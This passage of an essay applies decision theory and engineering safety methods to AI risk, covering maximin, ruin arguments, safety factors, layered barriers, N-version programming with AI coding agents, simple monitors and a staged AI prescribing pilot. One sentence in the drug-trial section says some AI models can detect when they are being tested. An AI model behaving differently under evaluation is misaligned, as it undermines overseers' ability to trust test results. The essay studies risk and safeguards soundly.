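The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to identify the cases in which the rule does make sense. Drawing on conditions set out by the political philosopher John Rawls, he would use it only when:

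1. the choosers lack probabilities, or have good reason to doubt the ones they have;
2. they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner (2004) argued that climate change plausibly meets the first three. On the second, he cited estimates that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had calculated that such a loss would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062.

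Advanced AI meets the first condition, since nobody has reliable probabilities, and human extinction would meet the third. The second depends on the precaution. Most people would probably care little about getting a new model three months later, but a good deal about a permanent halt if AI could cure diseases that they or their children have. So Gardiner's version of maximin can support a short delay for testing without supporting a ban.

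The fourth condition is needed because someone with enough imagination can connect almost any policy to the end of humanity. Even a ban on AI could leave people unable to stop a future plague. If every such story counted, all options would have the same worst outcome and maximin would rank them equally.

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, almost every rule recommends it, as all three did in the table. That agreement doesn't justify using maximin when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail.

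The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake shows that the rules can give opposite advice. Adding iron acetate to the water might save the lake, but it would harm animals that drink there. One group of scientists thinks the treatment will work, another thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die whatever anyone does. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, treatment yields −5, −5 or −17 in the three cases, and doing nothing yields −12, 0 or −12. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome of treatment is both a dead lake and harmed animals. Minimax regret favours treatment, because failing to save a lake that could have been saved means a regret of 7, while treating it without benefit means a regret of 5.

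Hansson thinks maximin gives the more precautionary answer here. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, partly because it gives some weight to benefits that people would miss out on. For AI, minimax regret has the advantage that it can support a precaution that isn't guaranteed to work. Maximin can count against a safeguard simply because it costs something and might fail, which is true of most AI safeguards.

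Buchak offers a rule between maximin and expected value, which lets cautious people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, while good outcomes still count. Suppose someone is choosing between law, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10, and failure in either is worth 0. The expected values are almost equal, at 0.99 for law and 1 for music. A cautious person might square the chance of success before using it as a weight, which gives about 0.98 for law and 0.1 for music.

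Squaring the chance of the better outcome in the AI example lowers the threshold at which delay becomes worthwhile from about 0.1% to about 0.05%. The quality of the tests makes a much larger, tenfold difference. People who disagree about how cautious to be might therefore do better to find out how much the tests can detect.

Buchak also gives a reason for caution that does not depend on ignorance of the probabilities. Someone choosing for other people, without knowing how they feel about risk, should not take a gamble on their behalf unless every reasonable person would take it. A musician may gamble with her own career, but an AI company's decision to release a model affects people who never agreed to the gamble. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this reason for attending to bad outcomes from a second one, that people should decide as though the probabilities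 were unfavourable when nobody can give precise ones.

### Ruin and tiny probabilities

A gambler who loses a tenth of his money can win it back, but one who loses all of it has nothing left to bet. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their argument in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* on this difference, and call an unrecoverable loss "ruin".

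A 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin may seem reasonable to take once, but the same reasoning would justify taking it again. After 1,000 such risks, the chance that at least one has ended in ruin is about 10%. After 10,000 it is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%.

Taleb and colleagues treat the loss of humanity or of all life on Earth as an infinite harm, because they measure harm by how long it lasts as well as how much it destroys. Any nonzero probability of infinite harm gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They conclude that society should not take an action suspected of carrying such a risk until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe.

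They restrict the rule to harm that can spread through a whole system and cannot be reversed. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough for local damage, and they regard nuclear energy as a more limited and better understood danger than genetically modified crops. A precautionary case against cigarettes existed long before the evidence was conclusive, but they say people could weigh precaution against other considerations in that case.

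The repetition argument holds only if the risk stays roughly constant. If developers halved the risk with each release, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total over an endless series would never exceed 1 in 5,000. If each new model were more capable and harder to control than the last, the total would rise faster than in Taleb and colleagues' example. The argument is a good reason to ask whether the risk per release is rising or falling, but answering that requires other evidence.

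A more serious problem with the argument from infinite harm is that a ban on AI also has some chance, however remote, of leading to human extinction, perhaps by depriving people of a defence against an asteroid. If both banning AI and allowing it have an infinite expected harm, the calculation cannot rank them.

Making the harm finite helps only a little. If the loss from a dangerous model were 10 billion instead of 10,000, delay would have the higher expected value once the chance of danger exceeded one in a billion. Policy would then depend on the largest disaster anyone could imagine.

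Taleb and colleagues reply that people can treat some risks as zero in practice. Life on Earth has survived natural variation every day for three billion years, so one more ordinary variation will not end it. This reasoning works for familiar dangers, but neither advanced AI nor a world that has banned it has a comparable record. They also argue that analysts can work out whether harm could spread through a system without knowing what form it would take. The second argument is more useful for AI, because a model on one hospital's isolated computer has fewer ways to cause worldwide damage than one with millions of copies connected to the internet.

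The philosopher David Resnik would instead consider only plausible threats. He counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for taking it seriously, such as that it fits what people already know or resembles past events. People can apply this test without assigning the threat a probability. The test rules out merely invented disasters, though people can still disagree about how good the arguments have to be.

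Precaution against AI does not have to rely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both groups' median estimates were above the 0.1% at which delay becomes worthwhile in the table. Someone who gives those estimates even moderate weight can use ordinary expected value to justify a delay that has only small downsides and comes with good tests.

### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

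In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. He calls the principle "strong" when it requires regulation on even speculative evidence of danger to people or nature, however much the regulation costs.

One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit of 50 parts per billion might have caused more than 100 deaths a year, so the principle seemed to require a stricter one. But a limit of 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Expensive rules can also kill people by making them poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites disputed estimates that one person dies for every $7 million to $50 million spent on regulation.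 At the lower figure, the stricter limit could have caused nearly 30 deaths a year, so the principle ruled out both limits.

Precautions can also replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that requires long trials for new drugs may leave patients untreated. A strict AI law could similarly delay a useful medical system or lead a developer to move to a country with weaker rules.

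Steel rejects two defences of precaution. The first is to consider only the danger that prompted the precaution, so that a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection would consider the infection but not the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel objects that a sensible policy on antibiotics has to take resistance into account. The second is to require a minimum standard of evidence, which he rejects because the harm done by a precaution may meet the same standard.

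His own solution first splits any version of the principle into three parts: how much evidence it requires, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution follows. He then requires the precaution to be proportionate, which he defines by two tests. A precaution fails the consistency test if the version of the principle used to justify it would also count against it. The efficiency test says that a government should prefer the cheaper of the precautions that pass.

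Suppose a government adopts a rule to restrict any activity that could, in a scientifically plausible way, cause a catastrophe, and uses it to justify three months of testing for a new AI model. The rule does not count against the delay unless someone can describe a plausible way for the delay itself to cause a catastrophe. A worldwide ban enforced by military threats would probably fail the same rule, because it could plausibly start a major war. If secure computers gave as much protection as the testing for less money, the efficiency test would favour them.

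This answers the charge that strong precaution must contradict itself, because a demanding rule can still permit some options. It is less successful against Sunstein's worry about the harm that precautions cause. A delay that kept a good medicine from thousands of patients might not count as a catastrophe, so it could pass the consistency test. It would also pass the efficiency test if no less harmful measure worked. Governments would still have to compare the resulting deaths with the danger they hoped to prevent.

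*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), which draws on the early Covid-19 pandemic, offers another way to decide when both a danger and the precaution against it could be catastrophic. It gives weight to whether people could still intervene later to prevent the worst outcome. A government can lift a lockdown that is doing too much damage, but it cannot undo the spread of a virus. Likewise, a regulator can approve an AI model after a delay, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied. This is close to the argument from option value and has the same exception for losses that build up irreversibly during the delay.

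### Many small risks

Precautionary rules often apply only when harm is sufficiently serious and sufficiently likely. In *Time for Caution*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020) points out that such rules face a difficulty because serious risks typically accumulate over time. One cigarette makes almost no difference to a smoker's chance of cancer, so a rule against taking substantial risks never forbids the next one, even though it forbids smoking 20 a day for 40 years.

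Vredenburgh applies this to AI. Each decision to develop or release a slightly more advanced system may add very little to the chance of catastrophe, while the whole series adds a great deal. A regulator who looks at one release sees a tiny risk and a large benefit, and may conclude that the principle permits or even requires the release, but one who considers the whole series may conclude that the releases should stop.

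Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and companies release 100 models, each with an independent chance of 0.05%. Every model passes, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is nearly 5%, so the series fails. The rule doesn't specify whether the government should judge the models or the series. Even a regulator who knows that the total risk is approaching the limit may see no reason to stop at a particular model, because the limit is vague and one more release adds little to the total.

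Vredenburgh sees no neutral way to choose between the two views. She expects culture and politics to decide how far ahead officials look, and their record on climate change makes her pessimistic.

Part of the difficulty comes from using a fixed threshold. Expected value gives the same answer for the series as for the single models, as long as the gains and losses add up. With the payoffs from the earlier table and perfect tests, releasing one of these models without delay gains about 10 and loses 5 on average, and releasing all 100 gains about 1,000 and loses about 500. But using expected value requires probabilities, and it fails for extinction, which would also destroy the benefits of every later release.

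A government could instead limit the total risk. Radiation safety rules do this for workers by limiting their yearly dose, even if each exposure is harmless by itself. Smokers often follow a similar rule when they decide to quit instead of considering each cigarette separately. An AI regulator could set a limit on the risk that a whole generation of models may add and refuse further releases once the models reach it.

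That would require someone with authority over all the developers, since otherwise each could claim that its own share was negligible. It would also require a way to measure how much each release adds to the risk of catastrophe, and no instrument does this the way a dosimeter measures radiation. A regulator might have to limit something it can count, such as the number of systems with access to critical infrastructure, and accept that the count is only a rough guide to the danger.

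### Thresholds nobody can locate

In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, the philosopher Tom McClelland (2026) describes a related problem in the debate over whether AI systems could suffer. Some philosophers argue that people should use modest resources to protect any system with a high enough chance of being sentient (having experiences that feel good or bad). McClelland replies that estimates of this chance have too wide a margin of error for anyone to say confidently whether a system meets the threshold, so the uncertainty that motivates precaution also prevents people from applying it.

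Another proposal is to avoid building any AI system whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland thinks this fails for a similar reason: people disagree about which systems this rules out. Some confidently deny that current language models are conscious, while others consider it an open question.

The same objection applies to a rule that developers must delay a model once its chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds some figure. But an observer can sometimes give advice without knowing the probability. Suppose the observer knows only that the chance lies between 0.1% and 72.9%, as in the earlier example of a disaster with three steps. With perfect tests, delay is worthwhile above roughly 0.1%, so the observer can recommend it wherever in the range the true figure lies. With tests that catch one danger in ten, the threshold rises to about 1%, which falls inside the range, and the observer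 no longer knows what to recommend. Less burdensome precautions and better tests both lower the threshold, so the observer needs to know less about the probability.

Instead of asking whether a system is conscious, McClelland would ask whether it has states that would feel good or bad if it were, which researchers can investigate. A system without such states cannot suffer, whether or not it is conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. We can answer no without settling whether sharks are conscious, because their eyes cannot distinguish colours. McClelland would have developers avoid building systems with states that would feel good or bad, though he admits this could mean giving up useful technology if advanced AI needed them.

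A safety regulator could make a similar substitution by asking what a model can do instead of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. A model that cannot break into a protected computer network will not do so, whatever its goals are. AI companies' safety thresholds mostly concern abilities for this reason. The substitution is imperfect, because testers can miss an ability and some harm comes from many systems acting together, but abilities can be measured.

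A deeper problem with the decision table is that it has only two columns. Maximin and minimax regret don't require probabilities, but they still require a list of what might happen. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can yet write that list for the most advanced AI, because nobody has thought of some of the possible harms. A drug regulator, by contrast, may not know how likely a new medicine is to damage the liver, but it knows what liver damage is and how to look for it.

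Carpenter and colleagues propose making the list longer. One team would write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and another, made up of insurance specialists, would estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The United States already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers estimated their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since some frightening stories look much less likely once somebody fills in the details.

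However many scenarios these teams write, they will miss some possibilities. Nobody can enter those in a decision table, so a precaution protects against them only if it works without its designers having foreseen the specific failure.

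## How do engineers protect against failures they cannot foresee?

Engineers often have to protect people against failures that nobody has thought of. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes four methods that many branches of engineering share. An engineer can remove the source of danger, build in spare strength, make a system shut itself down, or place several protections one behind another. Other methods include training and maintenance, and Möller and Hansson (2008) counted 24 in the literature on safety engineering.

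Hansson argues that safety means more than low risk. Engineers cannot put a meaningful probability on a type of failure they have never thought of, or on how people will behave around a new design. Drivers with better brakes, for example, have sometimes driven faster or braked later.

### Removing the danger

Engineers first try to eliminate the hazard, which Hansson calls inherently safe design. A builder can use a fireproof material instead of a flammable one, and a chemist can run a reaction at low pressure instead of building a vessel to contain high pressure. A fireproof wall will not burn even if the fire starts in a way nobody considered, whereas a sprinkler works only if it detects the fire and has water in its pipes.

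When a product has to be hazardous to be useful, engineers can keep less of it in process at any one time, so that an accident does less damage whatever causes it. Manufacturers used to make the explosive nitroglycerine in large batches that spent two hours in the reactor. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2006) notes in *Basic Design for Safety Principles* that they now use small reactors, which the nitroglycerine passes through in two minutes.

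Substitution works only if the replacement is safer than the original, and people can be wrong about that. Asbestos, for example, doesn't burn, but its fibres cause cancer.

### Safety factors

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the maximum load its designers expect. A bridge that can carry 80 tonnes but is expected to carry at most 40 has a safety factor of 2. People have probably always made their houses and tools stronger than necessary, but Hansson traces the numerical factor to the nineteenth century. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

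Engineers use safety factors to cover five sources of failure. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Source of failure | Example for a bridge | Can engineers give it a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loads than expected | Several overloaded lorries cross together | Often, but not reliably for extreme loads |
| Weaker material than expected | A batch of steel is below standard | Often, but not reliably for extremely weak pieces |
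| Imperfect theory of how the structure fails | The equations underestimate the effect of wind | No |
| Unknown ways of failing | The metal decays through a process nobody has discovered | No |
| Human error | A designer misplaces a decimal point | No |

Even for loads and materials, engineers know the probabilities only in part. Suppose they test some steel cables and find an average strength of 100, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. Two common statistical curves, the gamma and the lognormal, might both fit the results. On either curve, about 15% or 16% of cables are weaker than 80. But about 3 cables in a million are weaker than 40 on the lognormal curve, compared with about 47 on the gamma. Breaking a few dozen cables would not reliably show which curve is right. Hansson says that because collapses tend to involve such extremes, engineers often use a safety factor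 where they would in theory prefer probabilities.

Imperfect theory, unknown mechanisms and human error are even harder to account for, because they are faults in the engineers' own knowledge or work. Hansson finds it difficult to see how anyone could accurately adjust a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong.

A safety factor can still help. If an undiscovered kind of corrosion removed 40% of the bridge's strength, the bridge could carry 48 tonnes, which is more than it needs to. If it removed 60%, the bridge could carry only 32 tonnes and might collapse. The factor therefore protects people against corrosion the designers don't know about, but only up to a limit.

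Toxicologists use the same idea to set limits for chemicals that they cannot ethically test on people. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) explains that toxicologists start with a dose that had no observed ill effect on animals. They commonly divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people, such as pregnant women, may be more sensitive than others. If rats tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people would be 0.5. Toxicologists may divide again if the study was short or didn't look for every likely effect. They can usually choose a smaller factor as they learn more, but might need a larger one if they learn that people are unusually sensitive to the chemical.

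Safety factors come partly from experience. Clausen and Cantwell compare them to the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule allows for ordinary brakes and reaction times and is easy to follow, but nobody calculated the ideal balance between speed and safety to arrive at it. People keep to it because it works well enough. Someone choosing a safety factor for an entirely new kind of structure has much less experience to go on.

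Engineers can also estimate the probability of each failure and design to a target. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers need both this approach and safety factors. Probabilities help engineers decide which safety measures matter most, while safety factors cover dangers that have no meaningful probability.

### Automatic shutdown

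A boiler's safety valve lets out steam when the pressure gets too high. A dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep and lets go. Hansson calls this negative feedback, because the system responds to trouble by moving back towards safety.

Some of the best designs don't need to detect a failure to respond safely to it. On a train with air brakes, air pressure holds the brakes off, so if the air line breaks, the pressure drops and the brakes go on. The designer doesn't have to know whether the line will break because of rust, a collision or vandalism. Similarly, the arm on old railway signals moved to "stop" if its cable snapped.

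Leveson calls these safeguards passive. An active safeguard, such as a gas detector that closes a valve, works only if the detector senses the gas and the valve then closes. Passive safeguards are generally more reliable because they depend on simple physics, but they restrict the design more and are not always possible.

### Lifeboats on an unsinkable ship

Engineers can also arrange several safety barriers so that a later one still works if an earlier one fails. The first barriers usually prevent an accident, the next ones limit the damage, and rescue services come last.

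The designers of the *Titanic* divided its hull into sixteen watertight compartments, and the ship could stay afloat with four of them flooded. People therefore thought it unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. About 1,500 people died when it sank in April 1912. Hansson draws the lesson that improving an early barrier does not justify weakening a later one.

He then imagines that a shipbuilder produces a convincing plan for a truly unsinkable ship. The calculated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save. That money could save many more people elsewhere, so a cost-benefit analysis favours leaving the lifeboats out. Hansson thinks a good engineer would keep them, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

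Some invented numbers show how much this possibility can matter. Suppose the analysts put the chance of sinking at one in a billion per voyage, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake and the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance of sinking is then about one in ten million, a hundred times what they calculated. The cost of saving a life falls from $1,000 million to about $10 million, so lifeboats no longer look absurd.

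An analyst could correctly reply that this is still an ordinary calculation with the chance of error added, but the answer now depends almost entirely on the 1-in-1,000 figure, which is a guess. Hansson's advice has a weakness too. Any calculation might be wrong, so the possibility of error is a better reason to add a first set of lifeboats than a second, and engineers can't use it alone to decide when to stop adding barriers.

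### Barriers around nuclear waste

Sweden plans to bury its spent nuclear fuel behind three barriers. The waste company SKB will seal the fuel in about 6,000 copper canisters, each holding two tonnes, and surround them with bentonite, a clay that absorbs water and cushions small movements in the rock. According to *One of the world's first final repositories for spent nuclear fuel*, published by the Swedish power company Vattenfall, the canisters will lie more than 500 metres down in bedrock with very few fractures.

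Hansson says the repository would not need all these barriers by the usual standards of probabilistic analysis. He defends them because the copper might fail for a reason nobody included in the calculations. The clay would then, with luck, hold the radioactive material. The extra barriers may also reassure a sceptical public, though he isn't sure they do.

A Swedish court questioned the copper canisters even though clay and rock would also surround the waste. SKB's *Further documentation will provide clearer answers regarding the copper canister* explains that the court asked for more evidence on five corrosion phenomena, including pitting and the effects of radiation. SKB supplied more documents in 2019, the government approved the repository in 2022 and construction began in January 2025. SKB expects to start burying waste in the late 2030s. Finland uses the same method, and its repository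 received the world's first operating licence for spent fuel disposal in October 2026, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

### How a shared cause defeats several barriers

Suppose a system has three barriers that each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million demands (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100).

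Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a fire that burns through every power cable. Each barrier fails in 1 in 100 demands, so this common-cause failure happens in 1 in 2,000. The three barriers are then about 500 times as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent.

A fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly help. It would reduce the chance that all the barriers failed separately, but the fire would still disable everything once in 2,000 demands. Making each barrier ten times more reliable would bring the rate down to about 1 in 20,000, provided the fire's share of failures stayed at 5%. Cutting that share to 0.5% would have the same effect, and might only require running the cables through different rooms.

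The 5% figure is only an illustration, and real systems differ. Even with the shared weakness, three barriers are twenty times better than one, so the extra barriers are worth having. But an engineer who multiplies the failure rates without checking for common causes can underestimate the risk by a factor of hundreds.

### Programs that make the same mistakes

Software engineers have tried to protect against unforeseen failures with N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same use only about three times in a million.

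That was attractive because some software has to be extremely reliable. American guidance for airliners allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, which is far too rare to measure by testing. But the arithmetic assumes that different programmers make different mistakes.

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its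 answers with those of another program they had checked thoroughly.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed together. One program from the University of California failed on all 323 inputs that made a University of Virginia program fail. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

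Some of the students had misunderstood the same piece of mathematics. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference with exact numbers but sometimes gave the wrong answer at the computers' limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared mistakes came from an unclear specification.

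They studied short programs that students wrote for a single problem. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts and that engineers should not rely on chance to make programs different, but they did not claim that the method never works.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used the original specification and tested 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents made the same mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes smaller.

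Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the average for single programs came from one that failed 10,469 times, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. Voting could not correct a mistake that most of the group shared. Nearly a third of all possible groups failed, about 416 times each on average.

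Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve AI models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

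### A simple backup for a complex controller

Engineers can pair a complicated program with a simple one that they understand well, instead of writing several equally complicated programs. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Lui Sha, 2008) illustrates this with two programs that sort a list: a fast one that nobody can prove always works, and a slow one that its designers have proved correct. The fast program runs first, and a checker tests whether the result contains the same items in the right order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program takes over, so the list is always sorted correctly, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

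Flying an aircraft is harder to check, because nobody may be able to tell whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check something easier:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out what state the aircraft would be in if it carried out the command.
3. If the aircraft would still be within the range in which the simple controller can keep it stable, the monitor lets the command through.
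4. If it might leave that range, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller can take over.

The range is a set of operating conditions in which engineers have shown the system to be safe. The engineers don't have to know why the complex controller proposed a command or whether a better one was available.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its backup uses control rules developed for the Boeing 747, which had already been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

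This arrangement requires that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, that the backup acts in time, and that the backup works properly even when other things have gone wrong.

In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2009) explains why a simple monitor can avoid some of the trouble Knight and Leveson found. Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two programs, because both may fail on the same difficult input. But a very simple monitor may have no faults, in which case no input can make it fail. The main program and the monitor can therefore fail together only if the main program fails and the monitor contains a fault, and Rushby shows that engineers can multiply those two probabilities. If the main program fails once in 10,000 uses and the monitor has a 1-in-100 chance of containing any fault, the two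 fail together at most once in a million uses.

The 1-in-100 figure is a judgement about the quality of the monitor, not a count of past failures. To be faultless in Rushby's sense, the monitor must also have the right requirements, so a perfectly written program that checks for the wrong danger doesn't qualify. He thinks wrong requirements are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

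### When protections cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that extra protections can cause new accidents. A safety device adds parts that can fail or interact, and it can make operators confident enough to take greater risks. Perrow was mainly concerned with systems such as nuclear power plants, where parts affect one another in ways that nobody can fully foresee and one event can lead to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He thought that some accidents in such systems were inevitable, however careful people were.

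Leveson also warns that a more complex design makes the protections themselves more likely to introduce errors. If engineers cannot build a passive safeguard, they may need a sensor to detect the danger, equipment to test the sensor, and a monitor to check that the tests continue. Each addition makes the whole arrangement less likely to work when needed. Some protections, such as a device for destroying a weather balloon in an emergency, are also dangerous if they operate at the wrong time.

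Extra strength can also cause problems. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2003) points out that making a pressure tank stronger can create a new danger of explosion if the tank does burst.

Her example of a chemical reactor in England shows how a protective rule can cause an accident even when every component works. The programmers were told to make the plant's computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it froze the controls. By coincidence, a catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

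More reliable components would not have prevented this accident, because no component failed. Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system. Engineers should first identify the states that the system must never enter, then design constraints that keep it out of them. Here, the dangerous state was a reactor with catalyst and too little cooling. The engineers could have required the water valve to open before the catalyst valve, even without foreseeing a gearbox problem.

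The constraints have to cover people and organisations as well as machines. In the early years of the American missile programme, the Air Force put 71 Atlas F missiles into service, and four of them blew up in their silos within 18 months. The designers of one silo lift had allowed for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, but not for lowering it unfired. On the first attempt to lower one, the missile fell the last five feet and destroyed the silo. At another silo, people carried on with a test against the safety engineer's advice and started a fire.

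Perrow and Leveson agree that adding protections one by one can make a system harder to understand. Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power. Leveson is more hopeful that engineers can make dangerous systems safe by designing them as a whole from the start. Her reactor example supports this view, since opening one valve before the other would have removed the danger without adding equipment. It is less clear that engineers would have thought of that order before the accident, and Perrow's argument is about the combinations of events they miss.

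### What the methods require

Engineers can use these methods on a new technology such as AI only if they know something about its hazards. They can choose a fireproof material without knowing what will start a fire, but they have to know that fire is dangerous. Leveson's approach requires them to name the dangerous states, and they can miss one, as the designers of the missile lift did when they did not think of lowering a fuelled missile.

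Safety factors also require some theory of loads. Engineers can design a bridge to be twice as strong as necessary only if they know roughly how much it will have to carry and in which direction the forces will act. Similarly, when toxicologists divide a dose by 100, they assume, as Clausen and Cantwell point out, that a smaller dose is never more likely to do harm than a larger one. If that were false for some chemical, a larger safety factor could make people less safe.

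Automatic shutdown requires a safe state to return to. Leveson notes that nuclear power plants can use shutdown as a main safety measure, but aircraft cannot always do so because a plane in the air has to keep flying. The Boeing 777 therefore needs a backup that can fly it. Sometimes engineers can create a safe state by planning ahead. Early Apollo missions took a path that would have carried the spacecraft back to Earth if the engines had failed when it was due to enter lunar orbit. Most systems also need enough warning to reach the safe state before the damage is done.

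## How much can testing show about a system nobody understands?

Doctors prescribe many medicines without knowing how they work. The United States approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it steadies mood. Regulators can approve such a drug because trials compare people who take it with similar people who don't. If the patients on lithium do better and few come to harm, a doctor has a good reason to prescribe it. AI developers would like to rely on the same kind of evidence. They cannot work out a model's behaviour from its weights, but they can run the model many times and record what it does.

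### Why drug trials work

A drug company usually starts by giving small doses of a new drug to a few dozen people, most of them healthy volunteers, while doctors watch for harm. If that goes well, it tries the drug on perhaps a few hundred patients to find a dose that helps. It then runs a trial with hundreds or thousands more, comparing the drug with a dummy pill or an existing treatment. Researchers assign the patients at random, so the groups differ only by chance before treatment begins. Each stage limits the number of people an unforeseen harm can reach.

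Drug monitoring continues after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Once a million people have taken the drug, there will be about a hundred cases, and doctors have a chance of noticing the pattern.

Researchers can generalise from a drug trial because human bodies are similar enough for several thousand patients to be a fair guide to the next million. Doctors also keep to the range of doses the trial covered, and the company keeps selling the same molecule. The drug also works the same way whether or not researchers are testing it.

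The conditions of a drug trial are harder to meet with AI. Developers revise their models every few months, users give the models tasks that no tester tried, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Narrow medical uses, such as the one Utah is now trying, come closer to meeting these conditions.

### AI prescribing in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. The table, based on ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), shows how physicians' involvement falls in stages.

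| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

Nolla can move to the next stage of its Utah pilot only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, no patient has a serious adverse event and the state gives written approval. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tried the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The AI can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and human clinicians handle anything else.

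Restricting the AI to treatments such as acne cream limits the harm it can do, much as a dose limit would. The wrong acne cream seldom does lasting damage, so the state can accept the risk of learning from a few hundred patients. But the results will be a poor guide to how well an AI would prescribe heart drugs.

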